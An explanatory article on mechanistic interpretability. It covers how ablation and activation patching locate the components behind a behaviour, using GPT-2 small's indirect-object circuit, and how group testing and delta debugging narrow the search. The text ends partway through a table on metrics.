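# Locating the Cause of a Model Behaviour with Successive Yes-or-No Tests

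## What does it mean to locate a behaviour with yes-or-no tests?

Locating a behaviour in a neural network means finding which parts of the network produce it. Suppose a language model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model computes this answer with many millions of multiplications and additions, and its trained numbers aren't labelled by purpose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, therefore experiment on the model. They remove a part or replace its output, then check whether the model still produces "Mary".

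A component is a part of a network that a researcher can test separately. It may be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron, or even one direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Each test gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the behaviour depends on a particular component. A series of these tests can narrow thousands of candidates to a few, much as an electrician finds a fault by switching off one circuit at a time. The comparison is imperfect because other parts of a trained network sometimes make up for a missing component, whereas an electrical circuit stays dead while its breaker is open.

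### How a transformer adds up its answer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector it reads. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that after layer *l* the vector at a given position is

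*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

where *a*ₗ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and *m*ₗ is the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

This running sum is usually called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, and show that the heads within a layer work in parallel and add their outputs to it. Information can therefore bypass any component. A token's starting vector can even bypass every layer and go straight to the output, which seems to help with common word pairs such as "Barack Obama".

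This is what makes removal a usable experiment. Delete one head and the model still runs, with one term missing from the sum. But later components read the stream as well, so the deletion also changes what they compute. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a two-layer network to show the structure. If the layers compute functions *f*₀ and *f*₁, the output for an input *x* is

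*x* + *f*₀(*x*) + *f*₁(*x* + *f*₀(*x*))

Removing *f*₀ deletes the middle term and alters the last one too. A measured drop in the behaviour mixes both changes.

The running example uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer.

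### A behaviour is a number measured on a set of prompts

A description such as "the model works out who receives the drink" is too vague to test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by pairs of inputs and outputs on a specific dataset, so the choice of dataset is part of the definition. A researcher also needs a behaviour metric, a number for how strongly the behaviour appears on those inputs.

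The task of completing the sentence about Mary and John is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built IOI prompts from 15 templates, filling in common places, common objects and names from a list of 100 single-token English first names. Each prompt names the subject (John) twice and the indirect object (Mary) once, and the right answer is the name that appears once. Their main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

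How well the model does the task depends on how success is measured. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of IOI prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a benchmark, gives the same model an accuracy of 79.7%. This second measure is stricter because the right name must be the top prediction for the next token, and some other word can outrank both names. A component that helps the model predict a name rather than another kind of word would therefore matter a good deal for the second measure but hardly at all for the first.

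The dataset matters just as much. Wang and colleagues added an innocuous sentence to the prompts, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Some of the heads they had studied also attended to the extra "Mary", a pattern that never arises in the original prompts. Their findings on the original prompts therefore did not fully apply to prompts that a human reader would find just as easy.

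A badly chosen dataset can also bring in components that nobody meant to study. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. A researcher using them to find where the model stores facts about animals will also pick up components that merely favour common words. Adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger" cancels out the preference for common words on average.

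### Removing, replacing and reading out

The oldest of the tests comes from medicine. Neurologists have long inferred what a region of the brain does from what patients lose when it is damaged: in 1861 Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to a lesion in the left frontal lobe. Ablation is the same experiment on a network. The researcher replaces a component's output with an uninformative value and sees whether the behaviour survives. Zero is the simplest value, but later components may rely on the usual level of a head's output, so Wang and colleagues used an average instead. They took it over sentences with three unrelated names, in which nobody appears twice. The average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place and loses the information about which name repeats. (The choice of replacement value can change the verdict.)

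Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value the same component takes on a different prompt. It draws on causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug might act on a disease directly and also give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which then affects the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To find how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set only that neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. In a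 related experiment on GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, changing ten was enough to match the effect of changing them all. Researchers can run the same sentence through the same model under both conditions, whereas a patient in a drug trial either takes the drug or does not.

Patching needs a matched pair of prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. The choice of pair determines what the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out components that handle the landmark, because the prompts are otherwise the same, while pairing it with an Italian version picks out components that track the language. Ablating a component would disturb the answer if the component mattered for either the landmark or the language.

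The replacement can run in two directions:

- **Noising** runs the clean prompt with one component set to its corrupted value. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary.
- **Denoising** runs the corrupted prompt with one component set to its clean value. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Standard tools have since incorporated the distinction. For example, *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers. It offers noising to test necessity and denoising to test sufficiency, with a preferred and a rejected answer as the pair.

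Causal tracing is the best-known early use of denoising on language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle", and corrupted them by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's name. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 over the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to four models that generate text by filling in masked words. It finds a similar early site at the end of the subject's name and a second site late in the network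 where the answer appears.

A probe, by contrast, does not intervene on the model. The researcher trains a small classifier to read some property from the activations, such as whether the current name has already appeared in the sentence. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that point, but the model may not use it. Vig and colleagues object that a representation may hold information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the model had learned from what the probe learned in training. A yes from a probe therefore establishes less than a yes from patching.

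### The IOI circuit, and what locating leaves unexplained

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the output, mainly with path patching, which replaces activations only along chosen paths through the network. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes.

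| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
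| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Matter little until the name movers are gone, then make up for much of the loss |

To check the circuit, they ablated the attention heads outside it and measured the behaviour again. The logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. They left the MLPs untouched, so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

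The middle and right-hand columns of the table came from different tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use "localisation" to mean finding which parts matter for a behaviour, without considering what those parts compute. Wang and colleagues used patching to find that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had a large direct effect on the answer, but they needed further experiments to learn that these heads copy names. They looked at where the heads attend and found that, on average, 59% of the attention goes to the right name. They then calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

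A researcher can also locate a behaviour while only partly understanding it. Wang and colleagues are confident that the four S-inhibition heads matter, but they list those heads' attention patterns among the things they do not understand. Yes-or-no tests find the location, which may be all a researcher needs to repair or switch off a behaviour. Predicting what the same heads will do on unfamiliar text also requires an explanation.

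### From a measured effect to a verdict

None of these experiments returns a yes or a no directly. Patching a head moves the metric by some amount, and the first step is to put that amount on a common scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, follow the usual practice for denoising and divide the change by the largest change one would expect:

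effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit difference in each run. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. Most heads score close to zero but not exactly zero, so a yes-or-no test needs a threshold. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Wang and colleagues classified the eight otherwise unclassified heads with effects above 2% as backup name movers. They call this choice arbitrary.

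A line of the first kind picks out heads that differ from the rest. If many heads each contribute a similar small amount to a behaviour, the tests could return no many times in a row, even though the heads together account for all of it.

One of Zhang and Nanda's tests shows every step from prompt to verdict. The component is head 11.10, and the metric this time is the plain probability of the correct name. The test runs as follows, with Mary and John as the names in the prompts.

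1. Run the clean prompt, "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and save the output of head 11.10 at every position.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, in which "Mary" replaces the second "John", so that the right answer becomes "John". Record the probability of "Mary", which averages 0.03.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and record the probability of "Mary" once more.

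Over 500 prompts, the patch lowered the probability of "Mary" by 0.022 on average, from about 3% to below 1%. The mean change over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. A yes required a change below −0.027 or above 0.033, so the answer for head 11.10 is no.

The verdict is almost certainly wrong. Head 11.10 is one of the two negative name movers, and Wang and colleagues had already found, with a different method, that it noticeably lowers the model's score on the task. When Zhang and Nanda use the logit difference instead of probability as the metric, with the same prompts and saved outputs, the head passes the threshold. A search that relied on the first answer would have wrongly excluded the head from the circuit.

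## How does a sequence of tests narrow down a cause, and what must hold for it to work?

Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 tests, but testing them in groups can take far fewer. Ablating 72 heads takes one run of the model, just as ablating one head does. If the behaviour depends on a single head, that run shows which half contains it. The theory of such searches comes largely from blood testing and software debugging.

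### Halving and pooling

Suppose that exactly one head causes the behaviour, and that a test of a group is positive if the group contains that head and negative if it does not. Binary search then works as follows:

1. Test half of the candidates.
2. After a positive result, keep that half. After a negative result, keep the other half.
3. Repeat until one candidate is left.

The number of candidates falls from 144 to 72, 36, 18 and 9, and then to at most 5, 3, 2 and 1, so eight tests are enough. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) point out in *Group Testing* that a negative result is informative too. The researcher knows that the cause is among the candidates, so it must be in the half that the test left out. The search can therefore end at a head that nobody has tested by itself.

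Group testing began with the blood tests given to men called up for US military service. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed a way to find every man with syphilis without analysing every blood sample. The laboratory mixes the blood of, say, five men and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all five, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each man's sample separately. If a proportion *p* of the men are infected and each pool holds *g* samples, the expected number of tests per man is

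1/*g* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*g*

The first term is each man's share of the pooled test. The rest is the probability that his pool contains at least one infected man, in which case his own sample needs a test too. When 1% of the men are infected, the best pool size is 11 and the method saves 80% of the tests. When 30% are infected, even the best pool size saves only 1%. Dorfman concluded that pooling is worthwhile if infection is rare and testing a group is cheaper than testing its members separately.

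Attention heads easily meet the condition about how much work a test takes, but whether the important ones are rare depends on the behaviour. If three of the 144 heads matter, testing all 144 in 18 pools of eight takes 18 tests and at most 24 retests, or 42 in all. The IOI circuit, however, contains 26 heads, or 18% of the total, and at that rate Dorfman's method saves little more than a fifth of the tests.

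A counting argument limits how many tests a cleverer method could save. A series of *T* yes-or-no tests has at most 2^*T* possible patterns of answers, and each possible set of causes must produce a different pattern. There are 144 × 143 × 142 / 6 = 487,344 ways to choose three heads from 144. Eighteen tests have only 262,144 patterns, so finding three causes with certainty takes at least 19. By a related bound in Aldridge and colleagues, if every triple is equally likely, no procedure with 18 tests can succeed more than 54% of the time.

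For 26 heads, the same count gives a minimum of 95 tests, so even a perfect procedure would save only about a third of the 144 tests needed to check every head individually. Aldridge and colleagues also report a proof that group testing has no advantage over individual testing once causes make up 36.9% of the items, which here means 54 or more of the 144 heads.

With three causes, the obvious method is to run three binary searches, setting aside each cause once it is found. This takes at most 3 × 8 = 24 tests, which matches the general guarantee in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013). A researcher who does not know how many causes there are also needs one test before each search and one after the last to check whether any remain, which raises the maximum to 28.

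These searches waste some of their early tests. With three causes among 144 heads, a random half contains at least one of them 88% of the time, so a positive result adds little information. The mathematician Frank Hwang proposed starting with smaller groups. For example, a researcher can split the heads into three groups of 48 and search each separately. If each group contains one cause, this takes three tests to check the groups and six more to search each one, or 21 in total, close to the minimum of 19.

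### Fixed and adaptive sequences

All these searches are adaptive, meaning that the answers so far determine what to test next. In a fixed sequence, the researcher chooses every group in advance and can run all the tests at once.

For a single cause, a sequence of tests fixed in advance can be just as short. If the heads are numbered from 0 to 143 in binary, which takes eight digits, there can be one test for each digit, covering all the heads that have a 1 in that position. The eight answers, with yes as 1 and no as 0, then give the number of the head responsible.

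The same design can identify a component that isn't a cause if there are two causes. Suppose four components, A, B, C and D, are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first test covers C and D, and the second covers B and D. If B and C each cause the behaviour, both tests are positive, which gives 11, the number for D.

Fixed designs can identify several causes with certainty, but they need many more tests than an adaptive search. The number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of causes in a fixed design, but roughly in proportion to the number of causes in an adaptive search. Aldridge and colleagues show that fixed designs can match adaptive ones if the causes are rare enough and the researcher accepts a small chance of error. In an adaptive search, however, one wrong answer near the start sends every later test to the wrong group.

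### Delta debugging

Group testing assumes that a cause gives a positive result on its own, as an infected blood sample does. Software faults often break this assumption, because two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. This often happens when programmers merge work they have done in parallel. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, describes an update to the GNU debugger, GDB, that changed 178,000 lines of code and stopped the debugger from working with his graphical interface. The cause might have been a single change or a combination of changes.

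His method, delta debugging, applies some of the changes to the old version and tests whether the failure appears. The equivalent for a network is denoising several components at once. (What a programmer calls the failure corresponds here to the behaviour.)

Zeller's first algorithm begins like binary search, by splitting the set of changes in half, but it may test both halves. If the full set produces the failure but neither half does alone, the cause must include changes from both. The algorithm then searches each half with all the changes in the other half applied.

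Zeller gives an example with eight changes, in which changes 3 and 6 cause the failure only together. Applying just 1–4 or just 5–8 does not produce the failure. With 5–8 in place, adding 1 and 2 has no effect, but adding 3 and 4 produces the failure, and so does adding 3 alone. A similar search of 5–8, with 1–4 in place, finds change 6. The whole search takes seven tests.

A later algorithm, ddmin, can also discard a small part of the set when no half is enough. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe its loop, which starts from a set that produces the failure:

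1. Split the set into two parts and test each part alone. If one produces the failure, keep only that part and start again.
2. If neither does, test each complement, meaning everything except one part. If a complement produces the failure, keep it, reduce the number of parts by one (but never below two) and repeat the tests.
3. If no complement does, double the number of parts, up to one element per part, and repeat the tests.
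4. Stop when every part is a single element and removing any of them makes the failure disappear.

The result is 1-minimal, which means that no single element can be removed without losing the failure. Removing two elements at once might still leave a smaller set that produces the failure. Ruling this out by testing alone could require trying every subset, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

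Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, gives an example where changes 1, 7 and 8 out of eight are all necessary to produce the failure, and ddmin uses 19 different tests to find them. Testing each change alone would have taken only eight tests but found nothing, because the failure appears only when all three changes are present together.

For *n* elements, ddmin takes about log₂ *n* tests at best and *n*² + 3*n* at worst, which for 144 heads is about 8 and 21,168 tests. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the worst case arises when every test is inconclusive until the parts are single elements, and then only the last complement produces the failure each time. Splitting the set down to single elements takes about 4*n* tests. Removing each element then takes up to two tests per remaining element, which adds *n*² − *n* tests in total.

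Real searches have needed far fewer tests than this limit. Cleve and Zeller report that the GDB update broke down into 8,721 changes, for which the worst case is 76 million tests. The search found the one responsible change in 470 tests. Grouping the changes by the function they affected cut this to 97 tests, which took about four hours. In another case, the Mozilla web browser crashed while printing a page, and 57 tests reduced the page from 896 lines to one.

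Nearly all the tests in the ungrouped GDB search were inconclusive, because a random selection of changes rarely gives a working program. Delta debugging records these results separately from a yes or a no. A network produces logits however badly a researcher has damaged it, so nothing marks a test as inconclusive. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" can still be computed when the model has stopped predicting names, so the researcher has to check separately that the output still makes sense.

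### What makes a test decisive

A test is decisive if its answer correctly rules a whole branch in or out, a branch being one of the groups between which the test is meant to choose. For binary search, this requires three assumptions:

- **Monotonicity:** if a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour, adding more components never stops it. Without this, a negative result for a group does not clear the smaller groups inside it.
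- **Causes that show up alone:** there is a single cause, or each cause gives a positive result without the others.
- **Repeatability:** the same test gives the same definite answer every time.

Suppose that components A, B, C and D together produce a behaviour, and a researcher looks for the cause by denoising. Restoring A and B does not bring the behaviour back, so the search moves to C and D. Restoring C does not bring it back either, so the search ends at D. Several quite different situations give these same two answers:

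| What is true | Restore A and B | Restore C | Search ends at | Restore D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D produces the behaviour | No | No | D, correctly | Yes |
| A produces it, B blocks A, and C disables B | No | No | D, wrongly | No |
| A and C produce it only together | No | No | D, wrongly | No |
| A produces it, but the first answer is wrong by chance | No (should be yes) | No | D, wrongly | No |

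When B blocks A, monotonicity fails because A is enough alone but not with B. In all three cases where the search goes wrong, D has no effect. Restoring D by itself would reveal the mistake with one more test, but the researcher still wouldn't know the cause or which assumption had failed.

The right remedy depends on which assumption fails. Repeating the first test would probably correct a chance error. If A and C produce the behaviour only together, Zeller's first algorithm finds both. It also returns A and C when B blocks A, although A alone is enough to produce the behaviour. ddmin then tests A by itself, which distinguishes the two cases.

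Ablation fails in a different case, when A and C can each produce the behaviour alone. The behaviour then survives the removal of A and B because C remains, and the removal of C because A remains, so the search again ends at D. With denoising, restoring A and B brings the behaviour back, so the search ends at A but still misses C. Zeller treats the absence of such independent causes as a separate assumption, which he calls unambiguity. When this assumption fails, he recommends undoing the changes already found and running the search again.

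Repeatability matters more as a search gets longer. If each answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, all eight answers in a search of 144 heads are right only 66% of the time. Lee, Riener and De Micheli (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications*. Their tool for debugging chip-design software reduces a faulty case to its essential core, provided the fault is deterministic. Even then, the core may not be unique, and removing parts in a different random order can produce a smaller one.

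### When one item hides another

Some components work against a behaviour, as the negative name movers do in the IOI circuit. In group testing, an item that can hide another item's positive result is called an inhibitor. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2018) describes several kinds. In the simplest model, a test is positive only if the group contains at least one cause and no inhibitors. If A is a cause and B is an inhibitor, a test of all four components is negative, so a search that starts with that test to check for any cause stops without finding A.

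Other inhibitors cancel a positive result only when a group contains enough of them. Bui and colleagues add hybrid items, which act as causes under some conditions and inhibitors under others.

A researcher can identify an inhibitor by testing the suspected item together with a known cause. If the cause gives a positive result alone but a negative one with the suspect, the suspect is an inhibitor. But the researcher must first find a cause in a group that happens to contain no inhibitors, which makes the search longer. For *d* causes and *h* inhibitors among *n* items, Bui and colleagues cite a method that finds the causes in a number of tests proportional to (*d* + *h*) log *n*. Identifying the inhibitors as well takes a number proportional to (*d* + *h*²) log *n*.

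They propose using this model to classify biological neurons by their response to a stimulus. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, would count as causes, and inhibitory neurons as inhibitors. Some neurons can do both and would count as hybrids. To test a group, an experimenter would record whether a single neuron connected to the whole group fires, which gives a yes-or-no answer.

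The scheme is theoretical, and its main obstacle is anatomical, since a brain may not contain a neuron with the right connections for each group. Bui and colleagues suggest a more feasible version with a conducting fibre attached to each neuron, but it would only separate active neurons from inactive ones. Telling excitatory from inhibitory neurons would require electrodes that can track only about ten neurons at a time. Artificial networks avoid the anatomical problem, because software can restore or ablate any group of components, but inhibitors are still a problem in them.

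### Estimating monotonicity

If monotonicity holds, ddmin can skip many tests, because when a set does not produce the failure, no smaller set inside it will either. Cleve and Zeller note that this makes the worst-case number of tests proportional to *n* rather than *n*², provided that no test is inconclusive. If monotonicity does not hold, some of the skipped sets would have produced the failure.

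Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, skip these tests only some of the time. The probability depends on a running score *M*, which starts at zero:

probability of skipping = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*M*))

Whenever a set produces the failure, the method checks whether an earlier test found that a larger set containing it did not produce the failure. If so, monotonicity has been violated and *M* falls by one. Otherwise *M* rises by one. The probability of skipping a test is 50% at the start, 73% after one rise and 95% after three. In an example with an eight-line program, the method skips 16 of ddmin's 28 tests and still finds the two lines needed to reproduce the bug.

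Tao and Xue added the method to CHISEL, an existing tool for shrinking programs, and tried it on 30 programs written in C. The combination ran 80.5% fewer tests on average than CHISEL alone. It also took 59.2% less time where the searches finished within a three-hour limit.

Violations did occur. On one program that triggered a compiler bug, the method skipped four tests that would have been positive. In three, a larger version of the program ran correctly but a smaller version inside it triggered the bug, because removing "if" statements allowed the compiler to optimise more aggressively. In the fourth, the larger version did not compile, and the method treated this inconclusive result as a no. The final program was 1.3% larger than the one CHISEL produced alone.

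The score is weak evidence of monotonicity. It rises when a set produces the failure and no larger set containing it has tested negative, but such a result could not have revealed a violation. As the score rises, the method more often skips the tests that could reveal one. Wrongly skipping a test does limited damage because ddmin keeps only sets that have produced the failure. The result can contain unnecessary elements, but it still reproduces the failure. Binary search lacks this protection because after a negative result it keeps the half it has not tested.

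## What does a single ablation or patching test measure?

A binary search needs every answer to be right, but the answer for a single component can change with seemingly technical details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies of language models and found that no two had set up their ablations the same way. When they varied the set-up on other researchers' published circuits, including the IOI circuit, the faithfulness scores often changed significantly. For a yes-or-no test, the choices that matter most are the replacement value, the metric, the threshold and the direction of the patch.

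### The replacement value

A researcher who removes a component's output has to put something in its place. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways this can harm the behaviour. Deletion is the loss of the information the original output carried about the prompt, and only this harm reflects what the component contributes. Spoofing occurs when the replacement carries wrong information of its own. Later components may then respond as they would to a different prompt, or they may receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training and produce nonsense.

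Suppose, to simplify, that a head outputs a single number, which is 4 when John is the repeated name and 6 when Mary is. Replacing it with 0 removes the difference between 4 and 6, but also gives later components a number far outside the range they normally receive. Replacing it with the mean, 5, removes the difference and stays within that range, although no prompt produces a 5. Replacing it with the value from a randomly chosen prompt always gives a 4 or a 6, but half the time that value signals the wrong name.

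| Replacement | What goes in | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The whole output, including any part that is the same on every prompt | Later components may never normally receive a zero |
| Mean | The average output over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across that set | The average may be a value that no prompt produces |
| Resampled | The output on another prompt, drawn at random | Whatever varies across the set | The other prompt's information misleads later components |
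| Gaussian noise | Random numbers added to the output or, more often, to the vectors of certain input tokens | Part of the information | The network has never met such inputs, and the result depends on the amount of noise |
| Matched prompt | The output on a corrupted version of the prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | The test misses components that handle what the prompts share |
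| Optimal constant | The fixed value that harms the model least | Everything specific to the prompt | The researcher must train a new value for each component and dataset |

The last row is Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation. If *M*(*x*) is the model's output on prompt *x*, and *M*(*x*; *a*) is its output with the component fixed at the value *a*, they choose

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*; *a*), *M*(*x*))

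where *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. Like zero or the mean, *a*\* is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular one. No other constant does less harm, by definition. Random replacements chosen without regard to the prompt can't do less harm either, because their average harm is an average over constants. Whatever extra damage zero, mean or resample ablation causes must therefore come from spoofing.

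That extra damage is large. Li and Janson measured every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By their argument, nearly nine-tenths of the damage zero ablation measures for a typical component is spoofing. The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. The importance ranking from matched prompts had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation and 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

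Optimal ablation is awkward to use in a search because the best constant for one component depends on which others the researcher has ablated. The researcher therefore has to find new constants for each new group, which Li and Janson consider impractical for searches that test many candidate circuits one after another. The definition also allows *a*\* to be far from the component's normal values.

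#### Noise and matched prompts

Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with matched prompts in 2023, using denoising throughout. To study factual recall, they ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored the MLPs five layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported, but with matched prompts the peak was hardly noticeable. When they varied the number of layers restored, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts.

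Their IOI experiments suggest why. The name movers normally attend mainly to the right name, but after Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, whereas it recovered all of it with matched prompts. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head that helps with the task, appear to harm it. Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise can disrupt the mechanism as well as removing information, and they recommend matched prompts where possible. (They call their evidence for this explanation tentative.)

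The distortion can also blur a peak instead of exaggerating it, as noise did in the factual-recall experiment on attention layers. Li and Janson repeated that experiment, replacing the subject's vectors with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. Restoring layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. In a group of middle layers that seemed unimportant, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

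Even with a matched prompt, the experimenter must choose what to match. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that changing "Mary and John … John" to "Mary and John … Mary" alters both the correct name and its position in the sentence. Changing it to "John and Mary … Mary" alters the name but keeps the correct answer in first place, so patching no longer detects components that track only the position. This choice can determine whether patching detects the name movers, a central part of the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching detected just one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the test detected all three.

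#### States the network never reaches

Values from real prompts can also combine into an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with simple geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius *r*. One prompt puts them at the right-hand edge, (*r*, 0), and a second puts them at the top, (0, *r*). A patch that combines the first neuron's value from the first prompt with the second neuron's value from the second prompt puts them at (*r*, *r*). This is *r*√2 from the centre, or 41% further out than any normal state. The same problem arises for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

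Such a state is harmless if the difference has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real text, because the patch may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value that any of their prompts reached, so the pathways stayed inactive until a patch pushed the value above it. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. Distance from normal activations did not help identify these false successes, which on a pronoun task were if anything closer to normal than the genuine ones.

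In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% in one setting, where Liu and Chen trained a direction to patch after excluding the directions that carried the real signal. The danger therefore seems greatest when a researcher optimises the patch. But Liu and Chen checked the range of each neuron separately, so they could have missed abnormal combinations of normal values.

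#### Later comparisons

The choice of replacement value affects some results more than others. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and finds that the first layer's MLP is the most important for factual recall whether the replacement is zero, the mean or a value from another prompt. Only the size of the effect differs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a less stable result for the IOI task's backup heads, which matter little in the intact model. If the researcher ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time with zero ablation and 75% with mean ablation. A component's ranking seems to depend less on the replacement value when its effect is strong.

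*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that the choice of replacement value determined whether ablation could distinguish two groups of heads. With mean ablation, removing either group lowered the model's score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers therefore used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of switching a group off completely. This is a legitimate thing to test, but the result includes any damage from spoofing, and choosing a value because it separates the groups makes a positive result easier to get.

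Two controls can help distinguish a specific effect from general damage. One is to compare the ablation with other disturbances of the same size at the same place, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does in a vision model. The other is to check unrelated tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the 0.1% of neurons most associated with one type of task in a 32-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on those tasks and by 0.7 points on others. This difference would be surprising if zeroing only caused general damage.

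### The metric

The logit of a token and its probability are related exponentially, so the same contribution can look large or negligible. Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and changes nothing else. This multiplies the odds of "Mary" by *e*², or about 7.4, with the following results:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
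| 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.3 points | 1.99 |
| 20% | 65% | 45 points | 1.18 |
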